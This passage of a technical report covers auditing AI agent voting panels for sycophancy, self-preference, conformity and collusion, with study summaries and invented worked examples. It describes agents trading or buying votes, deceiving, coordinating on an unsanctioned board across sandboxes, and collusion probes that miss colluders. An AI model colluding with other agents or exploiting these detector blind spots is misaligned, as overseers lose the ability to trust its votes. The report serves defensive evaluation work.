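The average slightly overstates the favouritism, because the other judges also moved their own answers up, which pushed everyone else's down. If a judge moves its own answer up by *k* places, the other seven answers move down by *k*/7 on average. The gap is therefore *k* + *k*/7 = 8*k*/7, so *k* is about 1.07.

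Most of this may have an innocent explanation. A model that thinks a certain drug is best will recommend it, and will also prefer answers that recommend it, whether or not it wrote them. Ansari and colleagues are still collecting physicians' judgments, so it isn't yet clear whether the models overrated their own answers or the other judges underrated them. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) checks for overrating by comparing a judge's scores for its own answers with trusted outside scores of their quality. On a panel, seeded proposals can serve the same purpose.

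Chae and colleagues removed the writing by having ten models each choose sets of 20 story ingredients from the same list of 200, then score all the sets on a seven-point scale. Most models gave their own sets higher scores, but the advantage disappeared once the researchers adjusted for the quality of the sets and the strictness of the models, and excluded two models whose scores hardly varied.

They then told judges that a set was either "your own selection" or from "another language model", whether or not this was true. The same sets scored 0.43 points higher when labelled as the judge's own. Six judges raised scores for sets labelled as their own and lowered scores for sets labelled as another model's. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro only raised scores for their supposed own sets, while GPT-5.5 only lowered scores for the others.

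This design suits a panel well because it separates who wrote a proposal from who the voter thinks wrote it. If changing only the label changes the vote, the voter is biased, unless it has a memory of testing the proposal. If the voter still approves its own work at a high rate without a label, it may just share the proposer's beliefs and blind spots, as Goel and colleagues' results on similar models would suggest.

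Chae and colleagues repeated the experiment with research proposals scored from 1 to 10. Labelling a proposal as the judge's own raised its overall score by 0.20 and its novelty score by 0.24, but lowered its feasibility score by 0.12. Shifts this small would mostly change votes on borderline proposals.

Naming the model may have a different effect. When Ansari and colleagues named the model behind each answer, judges' average preference for their own answers fell slightly, from 1.24 places to 1.15 on the same 200 questions. A model may not recognise its own name, or may try to avoid looking biased. *UDA* (2025) reports that real names reduced self-preference in larger models and increased it in smaller ones. Evaluators should therefore test both "you wrote this" and the model's name.

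To create a stronger impression that the model was the author, Petrov and colleagues asked it to invent a theorem, replaced its reply with a false theorem from their collection, and then asked it to prove "its" theorem. Models accepted false theorems more often in this setting, by up to 15.6 percentage points, though the longer conversation may explain part of the rise.

### Why models agree too readily

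The usual explanation for sycophancy is that developers train models on human ratings, and people like agreement. In the preprint of Cheng and colleagues' study, participants rated sycophantic replies about 9% higher in quality than replies that didn't take their side, and they trusted the sycophantic model more. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes how a reward model, which learns to predict human ratings, could learn that agreement is good, and how the main model could then learn to agree even more to score well.

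Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested this explanation on three open models whose developers had released copies from each stage of training. Before instruction training, all three already sided with a user's stated opinion on about 72% of two-option questions. After instruction training, their sycophancy scores were at least 92% of what they would be after training on human preferences. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average.

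These models have only 3 to 8 billion parameters, and developers of larger ones may rely more heavily on human ratings. Their instruction-training examples may also come from models that had already learned to please people. Still, an operator shouldn't expect to avoid sycophancy by choosing voters without preference training.

### Measurements of 2026 models

Pulipaka and colleagues tested several current models and found at least one sycophantic failure in 26.2% of conversations with Grok 4.6, 27.4% with GPT-6 Astra and 64.4% with Gemini 3.8 Flash. These rates are probably higher than in ordinary use, because they wrote two versions of each scenario and, when only one made DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fail, kept that version.

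When a prompt told the models to put accuracy first, failures fell sharply, to 3.1% for GPT-6 Astra and 7.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Much of the sycophancy in these models therefore depends on their instructions, which an operator can change.

There is less evidence that newer models are less sycophantic without such instructions. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) found no significant trend among models released since 2024. In *The Granularity Gap* (2026), the average sycophancy score of Google's Gemini models rose from 1.43 in generation 2.0 to 1.83 in 2.5, then fell to 1.48 in 3.0. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) cites Anthropic's audit of its own models, in which Claude Opus 5.5 scored slightly better than Opus 5 (1.60 compared with 1.77, on a scale from 1 to 10 where lower is better).

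Most of these figures come from conversations with users, and models may behave differently when they vote on another agent's proposal. Pulipaka and colleagues found the fewest failures in conversations about science and technology, which is mildly encouraging for panels that review code.

### When critical voters reject good proposals

An operator who finds sycophancy may tell members to be more critical. This can reduce wrong approvals while making the panel worse overall. In the invented example below, 90% of proposals are good.

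| | Ordinary prompt | Critical prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of good proposals | 98% | 70% |
| Approval of bad proposals | 60% | 10% |
| Overall approval rate | 94% | 64% |
| Share of votes that are wrong | 8% | 28% |

An evaluator who seeded only bad proposals would see wrong approvals fall from 60% to 10% and conclude that the critical prompt had worked. The overall approval rate would also move into the range that Akkil and colleagues consider healthy. The evaluator would also have to seed good proposals to find that members now reject three in ten of them. The critical prompt would be the better choice only if a wrong approval were more than about five times as harmful as a wrong rejection.

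Researchers who study perception use a measure called d′ (d-prime) to separate the ability to tell two things apart from a general readiness to say yes:

d′ = Φ⁻¹(approval of good proposals) − Φ⁻¹(approval of bad proposals)

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function used earlier. In the table, d′ is about 1.8 with either prompt. The members have become stricter but no better at telling good proposals from bad ones. A useful instruction should both lower approval and raise d′.

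Overcorrection also occurs in real models. *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) trained older models on examples of models resisting users, then tested them. When a model had answered wrongly and the user tentatively offered the right answer, the model accepted the correction only 27.4% to 46.7% of the time. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) found that methods which reduce yielding to unsupported pressure often make models less responsive to real evidence.

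Such a trade-off may be avoidable. Pulipaka and colleagues' judge never found a model refusing to change its position when new evidence called for it, even under the accuracy prompt. The prompt's main drawback was that models became colder, more often ignoring or misdescribing what users said about their feelings. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, these failures rose from 5.5% to 41.8% of the conversations designed to test for them. They would matter little in a yes-or-no vote on a software change.

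Members may also need room to reason. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) found that when models had to keep their replies short, measures that stopped them from giving in to wrong objections also stopped them from correcting their own errors. With longer replies, the two effects no longer occurred together. An evaluator who asks members to reconsider should therefore allow full replies.

Some of the good seeded proposals should look suspicious at first. For example, a proposal might remove a security check in its first paragraph and explain in its third that a stricter check has replaced it. Members who reject a proposal should quote the passage they object to. If the stated flaw isn't in the text, or another passage deals with it, the member is probably objecting because the operator asked for objections.

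## Testing for collusion among voters

A model that always supports one other model's proposals may be deferring to that model or giving its support in exchange for something. Hiding the proposer's name lowers approval in both cases, so this test can't distinguish sycophancy from collusion.

Collusion also resembles conformity, because one member's vote depends on another's. But a conforming member would join a large majority in favour of anyone's proposal. A colluding member might vote against that majority and later back its partner's proposal, because the two share an aim, such as getting their own proposals passed.

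### Deals, returned favours and copies that act alike

Suppose agents A and B run on the same model, and each approves nearly everything the other proposes, including some proposals with obvious flaws. They may have explicitly promised each other their votes. They may have fallen into tacit reciprocity, where A supports B because B supported A last week, though neither suggested an exchange. Or they may find the same proposals convincing because they run on the same model. In that case, each would vote the same way if the other didn't exist, so they aren't colluding, but they can let through just as many bad proposals.

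The voting record may be identical in all three cases. Li and Hai found that repeated votes by one model hardly differ, so 98% agreement among copies of a model is not unusual. The order of events helps only a little in telling them apart. If voter A began to support voter B's proposals just after B first supported one of A's, A may have been returning the favour, or B's proposals may have improved.

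Votes are more informative about collusion when two members usually disagree but make an exception for each other. On a panel that approves nearly everything, few approvals stand out as exceptions. The evaluator therefore has to identify which approvals need explaining, then change the conditions that a deal would depend on.

### Measuring what a coalition costs the group

*COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) introduces a way to measure how much a coalition gains and how much the whole group loses. Its agents share out software tasks, treat hospital patients or schedule meetings by talking and then each choosing an action, not by voting.

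The method depends on an exact statement of what the group is supposed to achieve. In the software version, each agent claims one task or none, and the group's score is:

score = bonus for each task claimed + bonus for urgent tasks − cost of the work − penalty for duplicate claims

The penalty is higher for agents that lack the right skills or enough time. Since the score is explicit, Nakamura and colleagues can work out the best possible set of choices. The group's loss, which they call regret, is the gap between the score those choices would get and the group's actual score.

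A low group score doesn't show who benefited. The total is a sum of rewards credited to individual agents, however, so each agent also has its own regret. This is the best reward it could have earned, with everyone else's choices held fixed, minus the reward it did earn. The coalition advantage compares the two sides:

coalition advantage = average regret of the other agents − average regret of the coalition

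If two coalition members could each have earned 1 more point, and four other agents could each have earned 4 more, the coalition advantage is 3.

This measure can miss a coalition that takes the best tasks first. When the penalty for duplicate claims is large, an agent left with a poor task can't do better by switching to a good one that another agent holds. Its regret is then low, even though the coalition has left it worse off. The method also assumes that the auditor already knows who belongs to the coalition.

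Measuring the coalition separately is still worthwhile, because the group's total can look normal. In the hospital version, when a coalition included the agent that controlled shared supplies and was told to serve its own interests, the group's regret stayed about as low as with honest agents, but the coalition usually gained an advantage.

### What agents wrote and what they did

Nakamura and colleagues audited both messages and actions, because agents may plan to favour each other but fail to do so, or may favour each other without saying so. They used GPT-5.4 to score the messages for collusion from 0 to 5.

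The main experiment gave two randomly chosen agents a private channel and was repeated with 19 models. Each run had a control with the same tasks but no private channel. In one version the prompt did not mention colluding, and in the other it instructed the pair to maximise their own combined reward.

| Effect of adding a private channel | Prompt doesn't mention collusion | Prompt tells the pair to maximise its own reward |
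|---|---|---|
| Models whose collusion score rose by at least one point | 2 of 19 | 15 of 19 |
| Models whose coalition advantage rose | 11 of 19 | 15 of 19 |

The models' actions don't support the conclusion in the paper's abstract that most models tend to collude when given a private channel. If the channel made no difference, 11 or more of the 19 models would still show a rise in coalition advantage about a third of the time. The average rise was 0.31 (95% confidence interval −0.52 to 1.19), so the true effect could easily be zero.

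The messages did change. The average collusion score rose by 0.51 (interval 0.35 to 0.71), even though the agents were not told to collude. In an appendix, Nakamura and colleagues accept that the channel reliably affected what agents wrote but not what they did, and describe the result mainly as attempted collusion.

Even that may be too strong, because on the simplest of the three scales GPT-5.4 used, a score of 2 still means coordination that could be normal cooperation. In one example from the version without instructions, an agent claims a task and suggests that its partner take a different one so that they don't duplicate work. The extra channel also gave the pair more room to talk, and Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate the effect of secrecy from that of extra communication. A better control would give the same pair a second channel that everyone can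 read.

The researchers followed up one model, GPT-4.1 mini, with 50 paired runs, in which its coalition advantage rose by 2.18 (interval 0.07 to 4.30). They chose this model because it had shown a large rise in the first ten runs, and they seem to have counted those ten among the 50, so the true effect is probably smaller.

GPT-5.4's scores are also only a rough guide. Three people rated 36 of the transcripts, and the model ranked them much as they did on whether collusion had occurred (a rank correlation of 0.67). The match was weaker on questions about influencing (0.37) or deceiving (0.42) other agents.

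### Replacing the coalition's votes

An evaluator can apply the same idea to a vote by asking what would have happened if the suspected members had voted on the proposal's merits. Suppose a panel of ten needs seven votes to pass a proposal. A bad seeded proposal takes a total of 100 credits from eight members, gives 30 each to members A and B, and wastes the other 40. It passes by eight votes to two.

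The evaluator shows the proposal to fresh copies of A and B that have nothing to gain, and both copies reject it. Replacing only A's vote or only B's leaves seven in favour, so the proposal still passes. Replacing both leaves six, so it fails. An evaluator who examined one member at a time would conclude that neither had affected the result, although together they cost the group 40 credits.

### Offers to buy votes in Emergence World

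Reading messages can also make collusion look more common than it is, because agents offer deals they never complete. Akkil and colleagues found about 25 explicit offers to buy votes in the Grok town, but they list only two exchanges across all five towns as confirmed by the records.

The audit's rule for confirming a purchase required a written offer, a transfer of credits, and a vote for the buyer's own proposal. Neither of the two exchanges clearly meets it. In the Grok town, agents called Flora and Genome promised each other their votes and kept their promises, but neither transferred credits. In the mixed town, an agent received credits for its vote, then returned them and publicly rejected the deal. By a strict count, the audit found one completed trade of votes and no completed purchase.

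The records also can't show that the trade changed anything. Flora and Genome voted as promised, but each might have supported the other's proposal anyway. Flora's role description included instructions to lobby other agents face to face before votes and to use its resources to build loyalty, so Flora was partly following its prompt.

Akkil and colleagues used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to search 70,489 logged actions for wrongdoing. The model over-reported it. In the Grok, Gemini and mixed towns, it flagged 52 actions as deception. The researchers checked these against the records of credits, votes and other actions, and they confirmed 21, rejected 14 and couldn't settle 17. Some of the rejected flags were truthful complaints about real thefts, which the model had treated as fabrications. Others were offers of credits for votes, which were improper but not deceptive.

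The audit could also have missed deals. The classifier had no category for vote-buying, and it read 50 actions at a time, so an offer and the vote that followed it days later would usually have been in different batches. A deal based on a promise to return the favour later would also have left no payment to find. The audit gives good reason to doubt that all 25 offers were deals, but it doesn't show that there were no deals.

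### Finding the votes that need explaining

Political scientists face a similar problem with legislators, who may secretly agree to support each other's bills. *Revealing the Anatomy of Vote Trading* (Guerrero and Matter, 2016) looked for such trades in more than 9 million votes cast in the US Congress over 40 years.

They first estimated each legislator's political position from lopsided votes, where one more vote matters little and legislators have less reason to trade. They then used these positions to predict how each legislator would vote when the result was close. They counted a yes vote from someone likely to vote no as a deviation that benefited the bill's sponsors. If two legislators each deviated to help the other, they might have traded votes.

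Some deviations will match by chance, so Guerrero and Matter simulated votes at random from the predicted probabilities and measured how much reciprocity appeared. Their index uses the formula for chance-corrected agreement, with the simulated reciprocity in place of chance agreement.

The index was positive in both chambers, and higher in the Senate, but only when the search was restricted to yes votes to which the model assigned a low probability. If a legislator would probably have voted yes anyway, the vote is not evidence of a trade, and including such votes fills the data with false deviations.

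A panel with a 98% approval rate has this problem because nearly every yes vote is expected. But unlike a political scientist, an evaluator of AI voters can have fresh copies of each member vote many times on the same proposal, without names, shared history or anything to gain. A member's approval stands out if its copies nearly always reject the proposal.

Guerrero and Matter also warn that their method detects vote trading across a whole chamber but can't establish that every apparent trade was real. The same limit applies to testing a panel of AI models for collusion.

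### A worked example

Suppose ten agents, A to J, propose changes and vote on them for several weeks. A to E run on one model and F to J on another. For every vote, the evaluator asks 20 fresh copies of the voter to judge the proposal without seeing who wrote it. In 80 cases, nearly all the copies reject the proposal.

The evaluator then runs a second set of copies on these 80 cases. The evaluator picked the cases because the first set rarely approved them, which was partly luck, so the first set's results would understate how often the copies approve. The second set approves 5% of the time, so about four of the 80 live votes should be approvals by chance. The evaluator finds ten, which would happen by chance alone less than 1% of the time.

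Each of these ten approvals is an unexplained favour to the proposer. As it happens, each member did one.

| Model | Who did a favour for whom |
|---|---|
| First model | A for B, B for A, C for D, D for C, E for A |
| Second model | F for G, G for F, H for I, I for J, J for H |

Three pairs exchanged favours: A and B, C and D, and F and G. To find out whether three is surprising, the evaluator has a computer pick the recipient of each member's one favour at random from the other nine members. The evaluator then counts the pairs that exchanged favours, and repeats the process thousands of times.

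| Pairs that exchanged favours | Recipient is any other member | Recipient is a member on the same model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 19% |
| One | 38% | 44% |
| Two | 8% | 31% |
| Three or more | 0.6% | 6% |

When recipients are chosen at random from the whole panel, three or more pairs appear in only about one shuffle in 180. The pairs could reflect trading, but members may instead favour their own model, which they could do because the live ballots showed names. All ten favours went to members on the same model as the giver, which random choice would produce only about once in 3,300 tries. In Soffer and colleagues' experiments, models were similarly more likely to follow participants from their own group.

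The shuffles in the last column allow for this by choosing each recipient from members on the same model. With this restriction, three or more pairs appear in about one shuffle in 16. So there is strong evidence that something other than the proposals' content affected the votes, but only weak evidence that members traded votes.

A shuffle should also account for which models had more chances to receive a favour. If A and B wrote most of the weak proposals, they would often appear to exchange favours by chance, so the computer should pick them as recipients more often. It is also risky to single out a suspicious pair after looking at the votes. A panel of ten has 45 pairs, so a test with a 5% false-alarm rate would flag about two pairs even on an honest panel.

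### Changing the history between two members

The evaluator can test for reciprocity more directly by changing what a member remembers. One copy of A remembers that B supported its last proposal, and another remembers that B opposed it. Both then vote on the same weak proposal from B. If the first copy is more likely to approve it, A may be returning the favour.

The evaluator also needs to rule out two other explanations. A memory of success might make A more lenient towards everyone's proposals, so both copies should also vote on a weak proposal from C, who had no part in the earlier vote. A might also treat B's support for a good proposal as a sign that B has good judgement. To rule this out, the evaluator can make A's earlier proposal a bad one and tell both copies that it later failed. B's support was then a mistake, which gives A no reason to trust B's judgement more.

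### Reshuffling the panel

Changing who sits on the panel helps to distinguish a deal between voters from a preference for one's own model. The evaluator attributes the same weak proposals to B, to a new agent running B's model, and to a new agent running a different model. The invented figures below show how often A might approve the proposals in each case.

| Supposed proposer | A trades votes with B | A favours its own model | A approves most things |
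|---|---|---|---|
| B, after weeks of working together | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| New agent on the same model | 10% | 60% | 60% |
| New agent on a different model | 10% | 10% | 60% |

Only the first member's approvals depend on its history with B. A should vote before it talks to the new agents, because it might otherwise make a new deal with one of them.

On a live panel, the evaluator can draw five of the nine other members at random to vote on each proposal. A will then vote on about 56% of B's proposals. If the other voters approve B's weak proposals more often when A is one of the five, A may be lobbying for B as well as voting for B's proposals.

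### Closing the channel between voters

If two members arrange their votes by talking, cutting their private channel before they reach an agreement should end the favours. The channel may also carry useful information about the proposals, so the evaluator needs a control here too. The evaluator can compare runs where the two members have no extra channel, a private channel, or an extra channel that everyone can read. If the favours appear only with the private channel, secrecy matters, but if they also appear with the public one, the additional conversation may be enough to explain them.

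Nakamura and colleagues tested something close to the third arrangement. A language model read the private messages of a pair instructed to collude and posted any coordination it found on the public board. Over 40 paired runs, the coalition advantage fell from 3.80 to 0.42. The 95% confidence interval for this drop is wide (0.71 to 6.06), but exposure seems to have removed much of the benefit of colluding.

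The evaluator should also check that the voters have no other way to communicate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes agents coordinating on an unsanctioned message board, even though they were in separate sandboxes (Greenblatt, 2026).

Tacit reciprocity can work without private messages, because a public record of votes shows A that B supported it. Guerrero and Matter point out that legislators can use such a record to check whether a partner kept its side of a bargain. An evaluator can test whether members rely on the record by publishing only vote totals for a few weeks. If the mutual support fades, they probably were relying on it. If it continues, they may just like each other's proposals, or they may be keeping a promise without checking.

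### Changing what members have to gain

Colluding members expect some benefit, so removing the benefit should weaken their support for each other. If agents gain influence whenever the panel accepts their proposals, as they did in Emergence World, the evaluator can rerun the same votes without that reward.

A test for collusion should compare how members treat partners and strangers before and after a reward is removed, because the change can make members stricter with everyone. Suppose A approves 60% of weak proposals from B and 20% of those from strangers while the reward exists. Without it, A approves 25% from B and 15% from strangers. The gap has shrunk from 40 points to 10, so A's special treatment of B depended mostly on the reward. If approval had fallen by 20 points for both, the gap would have stayed at 40, and the reward would not explain why A favours B.

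Copies that merely share a blind spot should vote the same way with or without the reward. Agents that are used to supporting each other may keep doing so for a while after the reward is removed, so the evaluator should start some runs with no reward and no shared history.

### Checking a collusion detector

These tests take time, and an operator may prefer software that flags collusion automatically. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (Mohsin and Rahman, 2026) shows that such software can easily seem better than it is. In the paper's 2,500 simulated committee meetings, three to eight agents discussed a case for four rounds and then chose between a fair option and a target option. In some meetings, one or more agents had private instructions to push the target.

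A rule that checked for votes for the colluders' target option separated colluding groups from honest ones almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.990 (1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing). But it detected nothing before the vote, when there was still time to act. It also required knowing the target, which nobody knows in advance on a real panel.

Other detectors are probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity instead of its messages. To test them, Mohsin and Rahman added agents that refused the instruction to collude. A published probe couldn't distinguish these agents from the colluders (AUROC 0.46). Their reconstruction of another detector flagged 88% of colluders but also 85% of refusers. Both detectors seem to have responded mainly to the presence of the instruction. On a real panel, they might flag a member that had refused to collude and miss two members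 that had begun colluding without any instruction.

Mohsin and Rahman also trained a probe on agents that had all received the same prompt and could choose whether to collude. With the instruction removed from the text, the probe separated agents that joined from those that refused with an AUROC of 0.73, so it detected something about the decision itself. But at a threshold that allowed one false alarm per 100 meetings without collusion, it caught only 45% of attempts to collude.

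Monitoring the discussion has limits too. In 57% of collusion attempts, no colluder argued publicly for the target before the vote. The best detection method built from the members' public positions caught only 5% of attempts at the same false-alarm rate.

Their meetings also included agents that coordinated privately for honest reasons. An evaluator should include such cases when testing any detector. Two members that split the work of checking a long proposal may exchange many private messages and then vote the same way, and flagging them would penalize useful cooperation.

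## Combining the tests in one audit and redesigning the vote

Each test so far isolates one cause of a high approval rate. Several causes often act at once on a live panel, so an evaluator needs to run the tests on the same members and proposals and compare the results.

### An invented audit

Suppose ten agents vote on code changes, and a change needs seven votes to pass. The agents can see who wrote each proposal and which votes have already been cast, and they can message one another. They approve 98% of the time. An evaluator writes 20 good proposals and 20 bad ones, and each bad one has a flaw that a reader can find in the text. Fresh copies of the ten agents then vote on all 40 in four conditions, each adding one feature of the live panel. All figures in this audit are invented.

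| Condition | Approvals of bad proposals, out of 200 | Rate | First reading of the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private ballots, authors hidden | 60 | 30% | Leniency or shared error |
| Authors shown | 90 | 45% | Deference to authors |
| Votes also visible | 150 | 75% | Conformity |
| Messages also allowed | 160 | 80% | Possible collusion |

Members approve 99% of the good proposals in every condition. If they also approve 80% of the bad ones, an overall approval rate of 98% means that about 95% of the ordinary proposals are good. The high rate therefore mostly reflects good proposals, but the panel offers little protection against bad ones.

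The first 30% could come from general leniency or from a shared blind spot, and the spread of approvals across proposals shows which. Five bad proposals received nine approvals each, and the other fifteen received one each, an approval rate of only 10%. If every member had independently approved 30% of bad proposals, a given proposal would get nine or more approvals only about once in 7,000 times. All five remove a check on who may open a file, so the members share a blind spot for that flaw.

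The next 15 points look like deference, because a good reputation doesn't excuse a flaw the reader can see. The 30 points after that look like conformity, although the evaluator would need the control without a speaker to know whether it matters that the approvals came from other members. The last five points are the hardest to interpret, because members who can send messages can make deals but can also persuade each other.

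### Crossing the conditions

The size of each step depends on the order in which the evaluator added the features. To see this, the evaluator runs one more condition, with visible votes and hidden authors.

| Approval of bad proposals | Private ballots | Visible votes |
|---|---|---|
| Authors hidden | 30% | 35% |
| Authors shown | 45% | 75% |

In the original order, names add 15 points and visible votes then add 30. In the reverse order, visible votes add 5 points and names then add 40. Much of the rise occurs only when deference and copying combine, as in the earlier example of nine members copying one deferential voter.

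This changes the choice of remedy, because hiding the authors would cut approval from 75% to 35%, while private ballots would cut it only to 45%. The first table made conformity look like the main problem. It would have been a fair summary if approval in the new condition had been 60%, because names would then have added 15 points and visible votes 30, whichever was added first.

Interactions this large occur in real models. Kumarappan and Mujoo (2026), in *Not Just RLHF*, gave Llama 3.1 8B questions that it could answer alone, along with answers from four other models. When three of the four gave the same wrong answer, Llama switched to it on 12.75% of questions if the answers were in the user's message, and on 60.25% if they were presented as Llama's own earlier replies. When two or fewer were wrong, it rarely switched in either format. An evaluator who tested only one format could have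 called the model robust or fragile, depending on which format they chose.

*Beyond the Strongest LLM* started with names and votes hidden, then revealed one or the other but never both. Crossing the two conditions is meant to fill that gap. Revealing names didn't simply increase agreement, since three of the four agents voted for their own answers more often and ties rose from 14.1% to 23.2%.

Small details of the procedure can matter as much as the main conditions. In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) had agents answer a question and then face a unanimous majority for a different answer. Qwen3.5-4B gave in on 8% of questions when it could see its own earlier answer and on 89% when it couldn't. If members of a live panel can see their own first votes, the test copies should see them too.

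Ni and Zou also examined the models' internal representations, using questions with an unstated middle step, such as identifying the country before naming its capital. Models that gave in to the majority often still represented the country from their original reasoning, which Ni and Zou take as a sign that stated consensus can overstate agreement. The finding is suggestive, but a model can work out the country just by reading the question, so representing it doesn't prove that the model still rejects the majority's answer.

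A fully crossed audit of three features, each switched on or off, has eight conditions. If ten members vote on 40 proposals in each condition, the audit requires 3,200 votes.

### Counting proposals instead of votes

In the invented audit, ten votes switched from rejection to approval when members could exchange messages, and none switched the other way. If the switches were independent, chance would produce such a one-sided result about one time in 500. But all ten were on two proposals, each of which rose from four approvals to nine. Two proposals that each move at random will move in the same direction half the time, so the last five points may be noise.

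The step would matter if it were real, because both proposals now pass. To find out whether it is real, the evaluator needs to test more bad proposals rather than add voters. If messages affect one bad proposal in ten, always in the same direction, the evaluator would need about 60 bad proposals to expect six shifts. By chance alone, all six would go in the same direction about 3% of the time.

The same problem affects the first condition. The approvals cluster on five proposals, so the correlation between two members' votes on the same bad proposal is about 0.52. Under the formula for the effective number of voters, ten members are equivalent to fewer than two independent voters, and the 200 votes to about 35 independent votes. The margin of error around the 30% is therefore roughly 15 percentage points, compared with 6 for 200 independent votes.

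A statistical model can account for the grouping. Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, studied how often agents publicly back an answer they privately reject. They gave each task its own rate, drawn from a distribution around the average for that setting, and let the effect of the AI model vary by benchmark. An evaluator could do the same with proposals in place of tasks, and let the effect of names depend on whether votes are visible.

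Running one condition twice also helps, because it shows how much the vote total varies when the setup stays the same. When votes are visible, a change in who votes first can reverse the result on a proposal.

### From results to a diagnosis

The patterns below refer to seeded proposals, and several of them leave two causes open.

| Pattern of results | Likely cause | What else could explain it | Next test |
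|---|---|---|---|
| Members approve good proposals and reject bad ones in every condition | Genuine agreement | Flaws that were too easy | Add subtler flaws |
| Most members privately approve the same few bad proposals | Shared blind spot | Wrong labels on those proposals | Have experts recheck them |
| Private approvals are spread evenly over bad proposals | Leniency | Careless reading | Ask for the main features, then for the worst problem |
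| Approval falls when the operator prefers rejection | Sycophancy towards the operator | A changed standard for good proposals | Reverse only the preferred result |
| Approval rises when authors are shown | Sycophancy towards authors | Reasonable trust in their record | Use flaws visible in the text |
| Approval rises when votes are visible | Conformity | Response to repeated text | Show the same text without voters |
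| Approval rises only when authors and votes are both visible | Copying of deferential votes | Deference to well-known voters | Change the names of authors and voters separately |
| Approval rises only when members can exchange messages | Persuasion or collusion | Chance, if few proposals changed | Make the messages public, then swap the arguments |
| Two members favour each other, but not strangers on the same model | Collusion | Trust built on past good work | Change their shared history |
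| Two members favour everyone on their own model | Preference for their own model | Shared blind spot | Change only the model label |

Two rows can apply to the same panel. The invented panel has a blind spot for file permissions, and its members also copy votes that depend on the author's name, so fixing one problem would leave the other in place.

### Private ballots before discussion

Collecting private ballots first adds almost no work if the members are going to vote anyway. *Multi-Agent LLM Committees for Autonomous Software Beta Testing* (2025) describes a working version, in which agents propose an action alone, read each other's proposals and then vote. About 20% of proposals change after the agents read the others, which shows that they respond to each other but not whether the changes are improvements.

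Its final vote adds up the agents' stated confidence, so one agent at 0.9 outweighs two at 0.4. This could let a well-informed minority win, but it also rewards overconfidence. An evaluator should first check that the more confident agents are right more often.

Discussion takes the most compute. *Candidate supply and answer selection shape the value of LLM judging* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared four designs on 2,450 medical questions.

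| Design | Accuracy | Tokens used, relative to one answer |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | 39.9% | 1 |
| Majority of five separate answers | 41.1% | 5.0 |
| Five answers, then an open committee | 42.2% | 10.7 |
| Five answers, then an anonymous board of arguments | 41.9% | 6.1 |

The committee gained about one point over a simple vote at twice the cost, and the board's gain was small enough that it could have been chance. Having agents answer separately first didn't protect correct minority answers either. When the most common first answer was wrong but another agent had the right one, the committee still chose the common wrong answer 73% of the time and the board 60%.

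Mansuri and colleagues offer an explanation of when discussion can rescue such a minority. In their model, a member who disagrees with the visible majority hides its view with probability *c*. If it does, it comes to accept the majority's answer with probability *a*. Members who state their views may reconsider when they see dissent, and γ measures how strongly this moves them towards the right answer. When nearly everyone is wrong, the small group of members who are right changes each round by a factor of:

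1 − *c* × *a* + (1 − *c*) × γ

The group grows only if *c* is below γ / (γ + *a*). If *a* is 0.5 and γ is 0.6, discussion stops helping once members hide their dissent about 55% of the time.

They estimated these quantities for nine models by comparing what each agent told the group with what it answered in private. The gain from discussion generally shrank as *c* rose above the threshold, and telling agents to answer honestly increased the gain. Models that reason before answering hid less dissent but still stayed above the threshold, because they came to accept the majority's answer in private too. When the researchers forced agents always to state their private answers, only one of the four models tested, GPT-4o mini, improved. The other three had little hidden dissent to reveal.

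A second private ballot after the discussion is therefore a useful diagnostic. If it matches the public vote, secrecy won't improve the final decision, and the operator should look for better evidence or for members who make different mistakes. The experiments used structured messages instead of free argument, so the thresholds may not carry over to ordinary discussions.

### Choosing members that make different mistakes

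Model family is a poor guide to which models share errors, although mixing families is a popular remedy. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), a Gemma model and a large Qwen model made more similar errors than two Qwen models of different sizes. Adding a second model helped most when its errors were least like the first one's, regardless of family. The comparison covered only six arrangements, but it fits Kohli's finding that model family made little difference.

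Choosing the models that disagree most doesn't work well either, because weak models disagree with everyone. For two models, the following is always true:

1 − average accuracy = share of questions both get wrong + ½ × share only one gets wrong

When average accuracy stays the same, more disagreement between two models means fewer shared errors, but when accuracy changes, it may just mean that the second model is worse. *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?* (Kim, 2026) tested every panel of two to four models from a set of 30 and found that several common diversity scores mostly measured accuracy. After the paper controlled for accuracy, panels with more shared errors gained less from voting, but the effect was modest.

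Kim also found that a majority vote of three models beat the panel's best member in only 10% of panels. The figure rose to 19% when he used half the questions to pick the best member and the other half to compare it with the majority vote. This comparison is fairer because an operator can't know the best member in advance.

In *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026) start with the most informative model and repeatedly add the one whose votes most reduce the remaining uncertainty about the right answer, given the votes of the models already chosen. This reduction is called mutual information. They prove that this method would select the most accurate models if the models' errors were independent.

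One experiment used yes-or-no versions of medical exam questions, with 12 models to choose from. The correlation between models' underlying errors was about 0.7 to 0.8 within a model family and 0.4 to 0.5 across families.

| Panel of five | Error rate |
|---|---|
| Chosen by mutual information | 16.3% |
| The five most accurate models | 17.0% |

The method chose two OpenAI models, then Qwen3-235B, Kimi K2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, whereas ranking by accuracy would have put four OpenAI models on the panel. A rule that penalised all similarity did worse than both approaches because the second model it added was 66% accurate. On a general knowledge test, six models chosen by mutual information had an error rate of 14.1%, compared with 14.9% for the six most accurate models.

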